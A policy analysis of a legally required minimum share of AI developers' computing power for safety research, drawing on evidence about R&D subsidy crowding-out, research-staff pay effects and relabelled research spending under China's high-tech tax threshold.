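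The extra computing power can come from customers, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, or from capability research, which postpones them. Postponement gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of ability, but the world also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models. In the model, the pace of capability research varies with the square root of its computing power, and that computing power keeps growing, so halving the research share extends the 18-month period by only 4.1 months.

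Whether it does less harm to take computing power for safety from customers or from capability research depends on how much customers could use once capability research is finished. If they could use more than 63.5 percent of the total, a delay would deprive them of a lot, so they should give up computing power now. If they could use less, some should come from capability research. If capability research already uses more than about 64 percent of the total, a small cut causes little delay, so it should contribute regardless of how much customers could use later. Gan concludes that Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest capability research should contribute, but acknowledges that they do not list research separately.

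A developer may well choose differently from this regulator. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the racing labs left no computing power for customers. The 70 percent minimum in the AI Futures Project's plan would rule that out.

More computing power does not buy safety knowledge in proportion. Gan assumes that half of the learning at a 5 percent safety share would happen without dedicated computing power, for example by studying models already in use, and that the other half has diminishing returns:

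> speed of learning, compared with a 5 percent share = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5 percent)

Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent would speed up learning by about a fifth, and raising it to 25 percent would speed it up by 62 percent. These figures are assumptions about how safety research works, and nobody has measured them.

In the main example, customers may lose the equivalent of about two months of services out of 18. That loss allows a safety share of 14.8 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If the developer does more of the safety research early, the chance falls to 51 percent. The starting figure of 75 percent is an input from the AI Futures Project's example. If the starting figure is 25 percent instead, doing more of the research early lowers the chance to 14 percent.

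Both proposals for a rising floor conflict with the best timing in this model. The early-heavy plan starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety and then cuts back, because early knowledge reduces every later danger and customers lose less from the diverted computing power while models are weaker. The AI Futures Project would start at 5 percent, and ptd would raise the share as capabilities grow. Starting low would give a regulator time to find out whether companies are doing real safety research. But if the floor is still at 5 percent when AI begins to automate its own development, much of the benefit will already be lost, judging by the model.

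The right share is hard to choose in advance when safety research also makes models more capable, an effect called a spillover. Gan tests fixed shares against 13 assumptions about safety research. In the ten without spillovers, the chance of catastrophe under the share chosen in advance is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than a fully informed regulator could achieve with the same kind of rule. With spillovers, the gap can reach 5.9 points when customers can use the freed computing power. In those cases, safety research makes new capabilities available sooner, so customers lose less from a given share and an informed regulator could have required a larger one. A regulator who learned whether spillovers exist could close the whole 5.9-point gap, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not narrow it.

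This model assumes that the regulator sets the share of computing power used for safety, can see how the developer uses its computing power, and can enforce the allocation. It also assumes that the developer has no aims of its own and that the safety share never falls below its starting value. Every percentage point the regulator adds is therefore a real increase, with no crowding out or relabelling. The results describe the effect of such an increase, so an official who treats a statutory percentage as a real increase will overestimate its benefit.

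The learning formula gives a rough estimate of the error that relabelling could cause. A real increase in the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent speeds up learning by 36 percent. If half of that increase is relabelled work, the real share is only 9.9 percent and learning speeds up by 20 percent. Almost half of the benefit is lost, and the loss would be larger if the first few percentage points were not worth the most.

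### The boundary with capability research

Rules that limit capability research, like those that set a minimum safety share, need a definition of the activities they cover. Westover and Sheffield require that restricting these activities would substantially slow AI progress, that it would still do so if companies reorganised or redescribed their work, and that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply the definition. Classifying everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three requirements, but they reject this partly because companies could then not use the remaining computing power for safety. Their definition excludes some activities, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", but they would include these if the definition proved too hard to apply.

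A safety floor could not use that fallback, because nothing would be left to count. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses few chips as negligible. This makes sense when the purpose is to slow training, but under a floor, a small team's important discovery would hardly count.

The definition of safety research limits how much existing work a developer can relabel. Suppose a developer has 4 percent of its computing power in narrow safety research and another 12 percent in mixed projects. Under a strict definition, a 25 percent floor requires 21 more percentage points of safety research. If the law also counts mixed projects, the floor requires only 9 more, because the official safety share rises by 12 points without any change in the work. The strict definition seems better for additionality, but it can also displace useful work, because the developer might move people and chips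 from mixed projects to narrow ones that count. If 5 of the 21 new points came from mixed projects that were half about safety, the developer would lose 2.5 points of real safety effort that the official figures had never included.

The regulator can't apply any boundary without knowing what the chips are used for. Dean and Larsen propose that companies record every task that uses their computing power, with details such as who ran it, on which chips and for how long. People and AI systems would then sort the tasks into capability work and other work. Each company would publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects outside the capability category. It would pick these projects at random, giving more weight to those that used more computing power. An outside auditor would verify the report.

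The project descriptions matter most for a safety floor, because they would let outsiders judge whether the work deserves the safety label. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the disclosures in their SB 53 safety frameworks at first, and later in financial reports or under a law with real penalties. They expect executives who could be punished for errors to check the numbers more carefully.

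Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that nearly every plan for slowing AI short of turning off the chips needs verified disclosures of how companies divide their computing power. Auditors would have to confirm that the reported split is right and that the records cover all of a company's computing power. Several years of early disclosures would also supply the missing baseline for a safety floor, although developers might keep their figures low if they expected them to determine a later floor.

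Measurements may be too imprecise to enforce a small floor. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown that companies want to resist, but think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, an auditor could not reliably distinguish a safety share of 5 percent, the opening floor, from zero. The same error would be tolerable with a floor of 25 percent.

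### Whether a common floor would free developers to do more

A common minimum would reduce the competitive pressure on developers who worry about safety. If the minimum were 10 percent, a developer that already devotes 10 percent of its computing power to safety would not have to change anything, while a rival at 2 percent would have to add 8 percentage points. IFP wants near-term policies to avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious companies, and a common minimum is one way to do that. Anthropic expects its own figures to change in a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that its present allocation depends partly on its rivals.

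Whether the careful developer would then go further depends on what was limiting its safety share. Suppose it wants a share of 15 percent but will not exceed its rivals by more than 5 points, for fear of falling too far behind. With its rivals at 2 percent, it stops at 7. If a floor brings them to 10 percent, it can go to 15, so the law adds 8 points to its share and to each rival's. This is crowding in, and a before-and-after comparison would show the careful developer rising well above the floor.

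But suppose the developer weighs each additional percentage point of computing power for safety against the products it could have built with the same chips. Requiring its rivals to meet a minimum share does not reduce what it gives up. Compulsory publication may even lead it to do less safety research, because it can read its competitors' results and move some of its own researchers to other work. A sincere developer could therefore cut back for good reasons, unless the published work also raises new questions that it wants to pursue.

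The pessimistic prediction is that companies will come to treat the legal minimum as enough. Teams inside a company compete for chips, and if the minimum were 10 percent, the head of a capability team could argue that the legislature had already decided the right amount. A safety team asking for 15 percent would then have to show why the law was wrong. This matters more when the minimum is lower, because more developers would have exceeded it without the law.

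Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a force that works against this. He asks people who join the company because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His account of this "Race to the Top" is about recruitment, and he has an interest in it. He also acknowledges that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom as well. Still, this is a plausible way for one developer's higher safety share to raise another's without a law.

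That route depends on differences between developers that outsiders can see. Dean and Larsen also hope for a race to the top, based on disclosures that competitors and the public can trust. A floor could preserve this competition if every developer had to publish its exact safety share. If the regulator announced only who had complied, a developer at 15 percent would look the same as one at 10 percent, and its safety team could no longer argue that the extra 5 percentage points attract recruits or good publicity.

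A US minimum would also equalize the burden only among companies that US law can reach. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, and restrictions lasting much longer would need an international agreement. A domestic minimum would do little to ease the competitive pressure on a developer that fears Chinese competitors more than American ones, and that developer would have a strong reason to devote no more computing power to safety than the law required.

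## Government subsidies for company research

When the state gives a company a dollar for research, the company can add it to what it had planned to spend, or use it for planned work and keep its own money. Since at least 1957, economists have tried to find out which happens, and Alonso-Borrego and colleagues list 77 statistical studies since the mid-1960s. Unlike a safety floor, a subsidy pays for the work, but in both cases researchers can't observe what the company would have spent without the policy.

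### Crowding out as a single number

The simplest analysis takes many firms, records each one's own research spending and its subsidy, and fits a straight line:

> own research spending = a + b × subsidy + effects of size, industry and other characteristics

The coefficient b is the change in a firm's own spending for each extra dollar of subsidy. For a firm that receives $100, different values of b mean the following.

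| Value of b | Change in the firm's own spending | Change in all its research | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −$100 | $0 | Full crowding out |
| −0.4 | −$40 | +$60 | Partial crowding out |
| 0 | $0 | +$100 | No effect on own spending |
| 0.3 | +$30 | +$130 | Crowding in |

Economists in this field usually use the term "additionality" only when b is positive, which can mislead outsiders. If b is zero, the firm spends as much of its own money as it had planned, and the whole subsidy pays for research that would not otherwise have happened. A study that finds no additionality in this narrow sense may therefore describe a policy that added a dollar of research for every public dollar.

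Many grants also require the firm to pay part of the cost. *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* (Lach 2000) describes an Israeli programme that usually paid half of a project's agreed budget. A firm that starts a $100 project only because of such a grant spends $50 more of its own money, so b is 1. A firm that would have done the project anyway spends $50 less, so b is −1.

Most firms have several projects, and a grant for one can change what they do with the others. Laboratory equipment bought for the subsidised project may make a second project worthwhile, or the firm may have to drop the second project because it has too few engineers for both. A firm that had planned the subsidised project anyway may spend the money it saves on something it could not previously afford. The next table applies Lach's accounting to an invented firm with a $100 project, half paid for by the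 state, and an unsubsidised $80 project.

| What the firm does because of the grant | Change in own spending | Change in all research | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the subsidised project | +$50 | +$100 | 1 |
| Nothing new, because it had planned the project anyway | −$50 | $0 | −1 |
| Starts both projects | +$130 | +$180 | 2.6 |
| Starts the subsidised project and drops the other | −$30 | +$20 | −0.6 |
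| Had planned the subsidised project, and starts the other with the money it saves | +$30 | +$80 | 0.6 |

An estimate of b averages over all these responses. If the subsidy covers half the cost of each project, an average of zero could mean that half the subsidy money started new projects and the other half paid for work that firms already planned to do.

### Why recipients are a misleading sample

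Suppose one firm plans to spend $10 million on research and another plans to spend $5 million. The first wins a $1 million grant and cuts its own spending to $9 million, while the second gets nothing and still spends $5 million. A simple comparison makes the grant look very effective, because the recipient spends $4 million more of its own money than the other firm. But the grant added no research, since the recipient's total is still $10 million. This selection bias usually makes research subsidies look more effective than they are, because agencies prefer to fund firms that already do a lot of research.

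Agencies have good reason to choose such firms, because officials do not want to appear to waste public money. They favour projects that are likely to succeed, which companies would often pay for themselves. Wallsten's *The R&D Boondoggle* describes this pressure in the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which US federal agencies give research grants to small companies. The program's guidelines told managers to judge proposals on technical merit and commercial potential, much as a private investor would. When the Defense Department's grants produced fewer commercial products than other agencies' grants, government auditors asked whether the department should emphasise commercialisation more. A manager could have satisfied the auditors by funding safer projects that did not need a grant.

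The auditors surveyed only companies that had won grants. A company that hopes to win another grant has little reason to admit that it did not need the last one. In Wallsten's sample of 513 firms, 61 had each won more than ten awards in three years.

Researchers have several ways to reduce selection bias. They can match each recipient with a non-recipient of similar size, industry, exports and past research spending, then compare the two. This fails if the firms differ in something missing from the data, such as a promising unpublished result. Researchers can also compare growth in spending instead of its level, which removes the effect of any such difference that stays constant, but not of one that appeared just before the firm applied.

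An instrument is something that changes a firm's chance of getting a subsidy but has no other connection with its research plans. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, estimated one equation for how many grants a firm won and another for how those grants affected it. The instrument was the total grant budget of the agencies each firm could apply to. Agencies had to spend these budgets, so a larger budget meant more awards, whatever any one firm was planning. The method would give a wrong answer if agencies with growing budgets served industries whose prospects were improving.

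A cut-off design compares firms that an agency scored just above and just below its funding line. If the agency funds every proposal that scores at least 80 out of 100, firms at 79 and 81 are probably much alike, so a sudden difference in their later spending is probably due to the grant. Wallsten recommends comparing winners with near-winners in this way. If the near-winners find private money for their projects, the winners might have found it too. But the result applies only near the line. Private investors may have been most willing to fund the highest-scoring proposals, so a cut-off study can make the whole programme look better than it is.

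The most reliable method would be to fund some proposals at random. The economist Adam Jaffe proposed this for a small part of the grants process, and Wallsten compares it to a drug trial. Policymakers tend to dismiss the idea as unrealistic.

### Results from individual countries

The best-known case of full crowding out comes from US small-business grants. Wallsten found that each development award, worth about $500,000 in the early 1990s, reduced a firm's own research spending by about $530,000, which puts b slightly below −1.

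This well-known estimate is imprecise. It rests on only 81 observations because only listed companies had to disclose their research spending. The published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the cut in company spending of roughly $80,000 to $980,000 per award. The data are good evidence that the companies cut their own spending, but the cut may have offset the whole subsidy or only 20 or 30 cents of each subsidy dollar. Most small companies in the program were unlisted and may have found it harder than listed companies to raise money elsewhere.

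*Do R & D subsidies stimulate or displace private R & D?* (Lach, 2002), the published version of the Israeli study, found by contrast that a subsidy of one shekel led small manufacturing firms to spend 11 more shekels of their own on R&D. For large firms, the effect was negative but not statistically significant. Because most of the money went to large firms, the average effect across all firms was only 0.23 extra shekels, which was also not significant.

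The matching condition alone would produce a gain of one shekel, so it can't easily explain a gain of 11. The grant may have helped small firms borrow money or start other projects, or the agency may have chosen small firms that were about to grow quickly. The average b of 0.23 is easier to interpret. If every grant paid half of a project's cost and firms changed nothing else, it would mean that about 62 percent of the money went to projects that would not otherwise have happened, and 38 percent went to projects that would have happened anyway.

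The same French data can show either crowding in or crowding out, depending on how researchers compare the companies. *Additionality or crowding-out?* (Marino, Lhuillery and colleagues, 2016) matched subsidised and unsubsidised French companies from 1993 to 2009. Companies that received only subsidies spent about 39 percent more of their own money on research than similar companies without them. But in most comparisons of spending growth, the more heavily subsidised group's spending grew by roughly 9 to 21 percentage points less than the other group's.

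Selection most likely explains the reversal. A company with an unusually good laboratory spends more every year, with or without a grant, and is also more likely to receive one. Comparing growth in spending removes this permanent advantage, so Marino and colleagues trust those results more. A weakness of comparing growth is that a company that raised its spending after an earlier grant and then kept it steady shows none. More than half of the companies that received only subsidies had received medium or large ones before. Matching on past subsidies reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

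The size of the subsidy also mattered. Small grants had no clear effect on growth compared with no grant. Among companies that also received a research tax credit, crowding out appeared at subsidies between €145,000 and €1.8 million, and it was stronger after France made the credit more generous in 2004. Among companies without the credit, it appeared at much smaller subsidies, between €20,000 and €55,000. Only a few companies with subsidies above €10 million seemed to spend more of their own money in response. These ranges do not suggest a simple rule for how much is too much. The data leave out manufacturers with fewer than 20 employees, which are among the firms most likely to need a grant.

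British evidence also suggests that subsidies affect small and large firms differently. Ugur and Trushin (2018), in *Asymmetric information and heterogeneous effects of R&D subsidies*, used data on 43,650 firms that did research between 1998 and 2012. Subsidies increased private research spending at start-ups and at young or small firms, but reduced it at older and larger ones. They were most effective at firms that did a moderate amount of research for their size, and less effective at firms that did very little or very much. They also crowded out private spending after the dot-com bubble and after the financial crisis, when firms had less money and expected lower profits from research.

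These results cast doubt on solving the problem by asking firms about their plans. On its application form, the main British funding agency required firms to explain why they needed public support and why private finance might not be available. A large company can answer convincingly even if it intends to do the project anyway. Ugur and Trushin also emphasise that an agency can check what a company spends but not how diligently its researchers work.

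Evidence from defence research is more favourable to public funding. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) found crowding in, meaning that companies spent more of their own money on research when government funding rose. They related private research spending to earlier government funding, using data on industries in many rich countries and on French firms. They used predicted changes in defence research as an instrument, because governments usually increase military research in response to threats and politics, regardless of a particular industry's commercial prospects.

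Their industry data can capture effects that comparing recipients with other firms would miss, such as discoveries that lead an unsubsidised competitor to do more research. But a defence ministry is often a customer as well as a funder, so a company may spend its own money to prepare for the next contract. A grant for an ordinary commercial project gives it no such reason.

### The average across studies

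About 60 percent of the 77 studies reviewed by Alonso-Borrego and colleagues found that subsidies added to private research spending. Counting studies is the simplest way to combine their results, but it gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. It also ignores publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals prefer clear results and leave others unpublished.

Meta-regression combines estimates from many studies, gives more weight to precise ones, and tests how the results vary with the data and methods. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (Dimos and Pugh, 2016) applied it to 52 studies published since 2000. It rejected crowding out but found no evidence that subsidies substantially increased private spending. The average firm seems to have kept its own research spending roughly the same and added the subsidy to it.

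In a later analysis, *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies*, Dimos, Pugh and colleagues (2022) estimated that private spending rises by 7.5 cents for each extra public dollar. They collected 347 estimates for subsidies from 25 studies and 251 for tax credits from 12. About 8 percent of the subsidy estimates showed statistically significant crowding out. The average relationship between subsidies and private spending was positive but weak, with a correlation of 0.025 to 0.051 after adjustment for other factors and publication bias. Economists who use this method often treat correlations below 0.07 as small.

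The 7.5-cent figure comes from a much smaller group of 56 estimates in nine studies, six of them about subsidies. These studies measure the percentage change in private spending when public support rises by 1 percent, and the adjusted average was about 0.015 percent. Suppose firms receive $20 of support for every $100 they spend themselves. A 1 percent increase in support is 20 cents, and a 0.015 percent increase in private spending is 1.5 cents. Dividing 1.5 by 20 gives 7.5 cents of added private spending per added dollar of support.

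If the average is right, a dollar of subsidy leads to about $1.075 of research spending, including 7.5 cents of extra private spending. The estimate depends heavily on the method. A simpler model that assumes effects do not change over time implies about 1.5 cents of extra private spending per subsidy dollar, but it fails a standard statistical check that the preferred model passes. In either case, the average effect on private spending is much closer to zero than to full crowding out or to the dollar-for-dollar increase a matching grant is supposed to produce.

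Better controls for selection tend to lower the estimates. Dimos and colleagues found smaller effects in studies that compared only firms already doing research, and in studies that compared changes over time between recipients and other firms. They found larger effects in studies that ignored selection. Publication bias in the subsidy literature also seems to have grown, with later studies more likely to report positive results. Their analysis adjusts for both problems, but it can't recover information that the original studies didn't collect.

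The average, taken over thousands of firms, is also a poor forecast of what five AI companies would do. Most importantly, frontier developers are large companies that do a great deal of research, and in Britain such companies were among those most likely to cut their own spending. They are also changing much faster than the manufacturers in most of these studies.

### When the money raises pay

Research spending can rise without an equal rise in research. Most of the spending goes on salaries. When a government increases funding for physics, the country cannot train many more physicists in a year or two, so employers compete for the existing ones. Part of the new money then raises the pay of people who would have done research anyway.

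Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this with US survey data on the pay of scientific staff. Government research spending raised pay significantly, particularly in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of research policy might be 30 to 50 percent too high. If the $1.075 above is too high by the same proportion, a dollar of subsidy would buy about 72 to 83 cents' worth of additional research, valued at the old rates of pay.

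Companies without subsidies must also pay more to keep their researchers, so they can afford fewer of them. A study that compares subsidised with unsubsidised companies can therefore overstate the policy's effect. If the subsidised companies hire ten more researchers and the unsubsidised ones lose five, the comparison shows a difference of fifteen, although the total number of researchers has grown by at most five.

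The scarce input under a safety floor may be computing power or people, depending on how the law measures the share. A developer can meet a floor for computing power with chips it already has. Moving them from capability research or customers to safety research does not make chips scarcer for the industry as a whole, so there is no particular reason to expect their price to rise. People who know which experiments are worth running are harder to find. A 25 percent floor could require a developer like Anthropic to use six times as much computing power for safety research, but it could not quickly hire six times as many experienced safety researchers. It might instead have its existing team run larger experiments, with a much smaller gain in knowledge.

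The pay effect would be stronger if the floor were a share of the research budget. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on 100 safety researchers, at $500,000 each, and the law requires it to spend $75 million. It could employ 150 people at the old pay, but only 125 if competition raises pay to $600,000, because $10 million of the extra $25 million would go to raises for the original 100. If ten of the 25 recruits come from safety nonprofits and universities that cannot replace them, the field gains 15 researchers instead of 50, while officially reported spending rises by 50 percent.

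The shortage may be less severe than in Goolsbee's case, because a developer can move some of its own capability researchers to safety. They already know the models and the tools, so retraining them should take months instead of the years needed to educate a physicist. AI agents could also help if they can do much of the routine experimental work, which would make computing power more important and the number of human specialists less important. But every developer would face the floor at the same time, and they would still need people who can judge whether a safety result is correct. Raising the floor on a preannounced schedule would give developers more time to train people before they have to outbid each other.

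### When the state requires the work instead of paying for it

A subsidy can increase research by easing a shortage of money. A company with a good idea but no access to credit can start work once it receives a grant, which probably explains part of the strong response among small firms in Israel and Britain. A safety floor provides no money and may even worsen a shortage, since chips that a developer moves from paying customers to safety research stop earning revenue. The positive results for small firms are therefore no reason to expect a floor to crowd in voluntary research.

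A research requirement also lacks the most familiar cause of crowding out, which is that a subsidised firm can cut its own spending and use the state's money instead. Under a 10 percent floor, a developer that already has a safety share of 15 percent receives no money to replace its own. If its share falls to 10 percent, the cause must be something else, such as rivals' published results or pressure from its own capability teams. Studies of subsidies therefore cannot show how likely a ceiling effect is. Wallsten's result does not justify expecting a full one, even though the small positive averages in the meta-analyses do not rule it out. Rules that require research without paying for all of it, such as China's tax threshold for high-technology companies, provide more relevant evidence.

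The problem of paying for planned work does apply to requirements, in a different form. A subsidy for a project that a firm had already planned wastes public money. A requirement to do planned work costs the government almost nothing apart from enforcement, but it adds no research. In the earlier example of three developers and a 10 percent floor, the law requires 10 points of safety research from each, or 30 in all, but at most 12 of them are new. Crediting the law with all 30 would be the same mistake as crediting a grant with every successful project it funded.

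A floor avoids one kind of selection bias, because it covers every developer and no agency chooses the recipients. But it also leaves no unsuccessful applicants for comparison, and even a floor that exempted smaller developers might have only one or two near the line, too few for a cut-off design. Comparing developers with each other would still be easiest, but the French reversal is a warning against it. If the developers with high safety shares are also the ones that comply most willingly, their shares are weak evidence of what the law achieved. Comparing each developer with its own earlier record can also mislead if something else changed at the same time. In France the effect of subsidies depended on whether a company also received a tax credit, and a safety floor would probably come with rules on testing, monitoring and disclosure.

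AI developers could rearrange their other projects in much the same way as subsidised firms. An Israeli company short of engineers could start a subsidised project and drop an unsubsidised one. Similarly, a developer short of safety researchers could move them out of useful mixed projects to meet a strict definition of safety research. It could do this without misreporting anything, because every hour it counts towards the required minimum really does go to safety research.

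A requirement would also take time to have its full effect. Alonso-Borrego and colleagues cite studies in which subsidies took one to three years to affect private research spending, since companies have to hire people and reorganise their work. A developer can reassign chips much faster than that, so under a floor the official share could jump in the first month while useful research caught up slowly. An evaluation after six months might overstate the floor's effect if it measured computing power, and understate it if it measured results.

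The closest parallel to a subsidy is the option in the AI Futures Project's plan for developers to donate computing power to safety nonprofits. Such a donation is much like a grant, and many of these nonprofits are small and short of money. Evidence suggests that small firms are less likely than large ones to use outside support merely to replace their own spending. But those firms can sell what they invent, and a nonprofit has no comparable reason to invest more after a successful project. Its donors may also give less once a developer provides the chips. Still, if the aim is for the required computing power to support work that would not otherwise happen, an organisation that lacks the resources for its next experiment is a better recipient than a developer that had already scheduled one.

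## Research shares set by law in China and Brazil

China offers a large tax cut to companies that spend at least a set percentage of their sales on research. Brazil requires electricity companies and the operators of its most productive oil fields to spend a percentage of their revenue on research. These are the closest precedents for a required minimum of AI safety research. China provides the better evidence, because economists have used its tax records to estimate how much of the extra research was real.

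### China's tax threshold

A company that China certifies as a high-tech enterprise pays income tax at 15 percent. Before 2008, most other Chinese-owned companies paid 33 percent, and a company of any size had to spend 5 percent of its sales on research to qualify. A reform in 2008 cut the standard rate to 25 percent and made the research threshold depend on a company's sales. In 2016 the government lowered the threshold for small companies from 6 to 5 percent, according to *Revisions to Measure for Certification of High and New Technology Enterprise*, a summary by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. Officials in Shanghai still apply the 2016 rules, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology's *关于开展 2026 年度高新技术企业认定管理相关工作的通知* (2026).

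| Annual sales | Before 2008 | 2008 to 2015 | Since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 million yuan (about $8 million) | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 million to 200 million yuan | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Over 200 million yuan (about $30 million) | 5 | 3 | 3 |

*Research spending needed to qualify, as a percentage of sales.*

Under the Ministry of Science and Technology's *高新技术企业认定管理办法* (2016), a company must also earn at least 60 percent of its revenue from high-tech products or services and have at least 10 percent of its staff working on research or related innovation. The research spending percentage covers the previous three years, so a company cannot qualify with one unusual year.

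Companies don't have to take part, but the lower tax rate applies to all of a company's profit, so one just below the threshold has a strong incentive to spend more on research. Suppose a company has sales of 1 billion yuan, spends 2.5 percent of them on research and makes a profit of 100 million. At the standard rate it keeps 75 million after tax. Raising research spending to 3 percent costs another 5 million and cuts profit to 95 million, but at the lower rate the company keeps almost 81 million. It gains even if the extra research is useless. If it had started at 1 percent, reaching the threshold would have cost 20 million and left it with only 68 million, so it would spend that much only if it expected the research to make up the difference.

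### Measuring the response from bunching

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. About 8 percent of them reported any research spending. Among those that did, unusually many large companies reported spending just over their threshold of 3 percent of sales. The same was true of medium-sized companies at 4 percent and small companies at 6 percent. Companies of each size clustered only at their own threshold.

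The tax cut caused this pattern. Large foreign-owned companies already had low tax rates before 2008, so they had little reason to seek certification, and their research spending showed no bunching. After the reform ended their special rates, they began to bunch at 3 percent.

To measure the effect on spending, Chen and colleagues had to estimate what companies would have reported without the programme. They sorted companies into narrow bands by research share and counted the companies in each band. They then fitted a smooth curve to the bands too far from the threshold for the tax cut to matter, and used the curve to estimate the counts near the threshold. If companies had only moved up to the threshold, the number missing below it should equal the surplus at or just above it.

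An invented group of large companies shows how this works.

| Research as a percentage of sales | Companies expected from the curve | Companies observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 400 | 340 | −60 |
| 2 to 3 | 250 | 150 | −100 |
| 3 to 4 | 160 | 320 | +160 |
| 4 to 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

There are 160 fewer companies than expected below 3 percent and 160 more than expected above it. If every company is at the middle of its band, 60 of these 160 rose by 2 percentage points and 100 by 1 point, and average research in the whole group rose by about 10 percent.

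Chen and colleagues used this method to estimate that the programme raised reported research in 2011 by about 25 percent among large companies near the threshold, 17 percent among medium-sized ones and 10 percent among small ones. These averages include many companies that did not respond to the programme. Half of the large companies that could have moved up to the threshold in 2011 stayed below it, as did about 80 percent of the small ones, probably because they could not meet the other conditions or found certification too costly.

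### How much of the increase was relabelled

Chinese accounting rules classify research as an administrative expense, along with office equipment, business travel and administrative staff's pay. A company just short of the threshold can therefore count part of a manager's salary as research. Inventing a purchase is much harder, because value-added tax gives the authorities a record of invoices from the other party to each transaction.

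Chen and colleagues looked for relabelling in the administrative expenses that companies did not report as research. A company that reaches the threshold by doing more research has no obvious reason to spend less on travel and offices at exactly that point. But these other expenses dropped sharply at the threshold, by 0.8 percent of sales among large companies, 1.3 percent among medium-sized ones and 1.4 percent among small ones. For a large company, 0.8 percent of sales is about a quarter of the research it needs to qualify. Companies in each size group showed no such drop at the other groups' thresholds, and selling expenses did not drop. Companies also did not seem to understate their sales to raise their research percentage.

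Some of the drop could have an innocent explanation. A company might have cut its office costs to pay for research, or started counting research it had overlooked. Chen and colleagues' main results barely changed when they assumed that a quarter of the drop was genuine, but they did not rule out a larger share.

The drop alone is also not enough to calculate the relabelled share, because companies that choose to qualify differ from those that don't. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company can stay below the threshold or reach it with some mixture of real and relabelled research. In the model, real research raises later productivity, but companies differ in how much it costs them to expand it. The risk of punishment for relabelling grows with the share of a company's reported research that is false. They simulated 30,000 large companies and adjusted the model until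 its results matched the tax records.

Relabelling accounted for an estimated 24.2 percent of reported research, on average, among companies that rose to the threshold. The share ranged from about 4 percent at the 10th percentile of companies to 42 percent at the 90th. Companies with the poorest research opportunities relabelled the most. Real research also grew, by 16.4 percent at the median company.

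Relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of all the research these companies reported, but for a larger share of the increase. For example, if a large company reports research spending of exactly 3 percent of sales, with the average relabelled share and the median real increase, its real research spending is 2.27 percent of sales and would have been 1.95 percent without the programme. Its reported research has therefore risen by 1.05 percentage points, of which only 0.32 points, less than a third, is real.

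A simpler comparison gives a more favourable result. *Online Appendix for "Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China"* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) estimates the average effect on all large companies near the threshold in 2009, including those that did not respond to the programme. Reported research rose by 14.6 percent and real research by 9.0 percent, which suggests that about three fifths of the reported increase was real. This estimate is imprecise, with a 90 percent range for the real increase of roughly 2 to 17 percent. Together, the two calculations suggest that the programme did add research, but that an official who relied on company reports would have thought the increase was one and a half to three times its actual size.

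Productivity is a useful check on whether companies did more real research, because relabelling other spending as research does not make them more efficient. Between 2009 and 2011, the programme raised productivity by about 1.2 percent among large companies near the threshold. In the model, doubling a company's real research raises its productivity by 9 percent, which is within the range that economists have found in richer countries. Earlier researchers had found a low return to Chinese research, which Chen and colleagues attribute to relabelled spending.

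Judging by patents, the benefit seems to have been uneven. Qiu and Tao found in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of high-tech enterprise qualification certification* that certification increased real innovation overall, but not among companies that China certified only once. It reduced innovation among new entrants, and its effect was weaker for companies that joined later. Qiu and Tao warn local governments against competing to have the most certified companies. An official who wants a high count has little reason to question a doubtful application.

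### Whether companies above the threshold came down

The surplus of companies above the 3 percent threshold roughly matches the number missing below it, which suggests that most of the surplus came from companies raising their reported research share. If many companies had instead cut their share to 3 percent from 7 or 8, the surplus would have been larger than the number missing below. The surplus is therefore evidence that the rule increased research spending, after subtracting the part that was only relabelled.

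This is only weak evidence against a ceiling effect. Chen and colleagues chose where to fit their curve partly by requiring the two numbers to match. It would also be hard to see a few companies leaving each of many higher bands. They got almost the same result when they fitted the curve only to companies well above the threshold, but that curve would also be wrong if those companies had cut back. A better check used large foreign-owned companies before 2008 as a guide to the normal pattern, because they had no reason to respond to the programme. The estimated increase for 2011 was then 27 percent instead of 25.

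Before the 2008 reform, companies of all sizes bunched at 5 percent. By 2011 that cluster was gone, and large companies bunched only at 3 percent. So some large companies that had reported 5 percent to get the tax cut probably reported less once 3 percent was enough. Chen and colleagues did not follow individual companies through the change, and some of the fall may have been in other spending that companies had relabelled as research. Still, the shift suggests that companies that raise their reported spending to meet a threshold will reduce it if the government lowers the threshold.

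Companies that were voluntarily above the threshold had little reason to cut their research down to it. A company that spends 7 percent of its sales on research because it expects to profit gets the tax cut without changing anything. It was free to cut its research before the programme existed, and the lower tax rate now lets it keep more of what the research earns. The Chinese data cannot show how an AI developer that does safety research for its reputation or from conviction would respond to a requirement.

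### Why a threshold can beat a proportional credit

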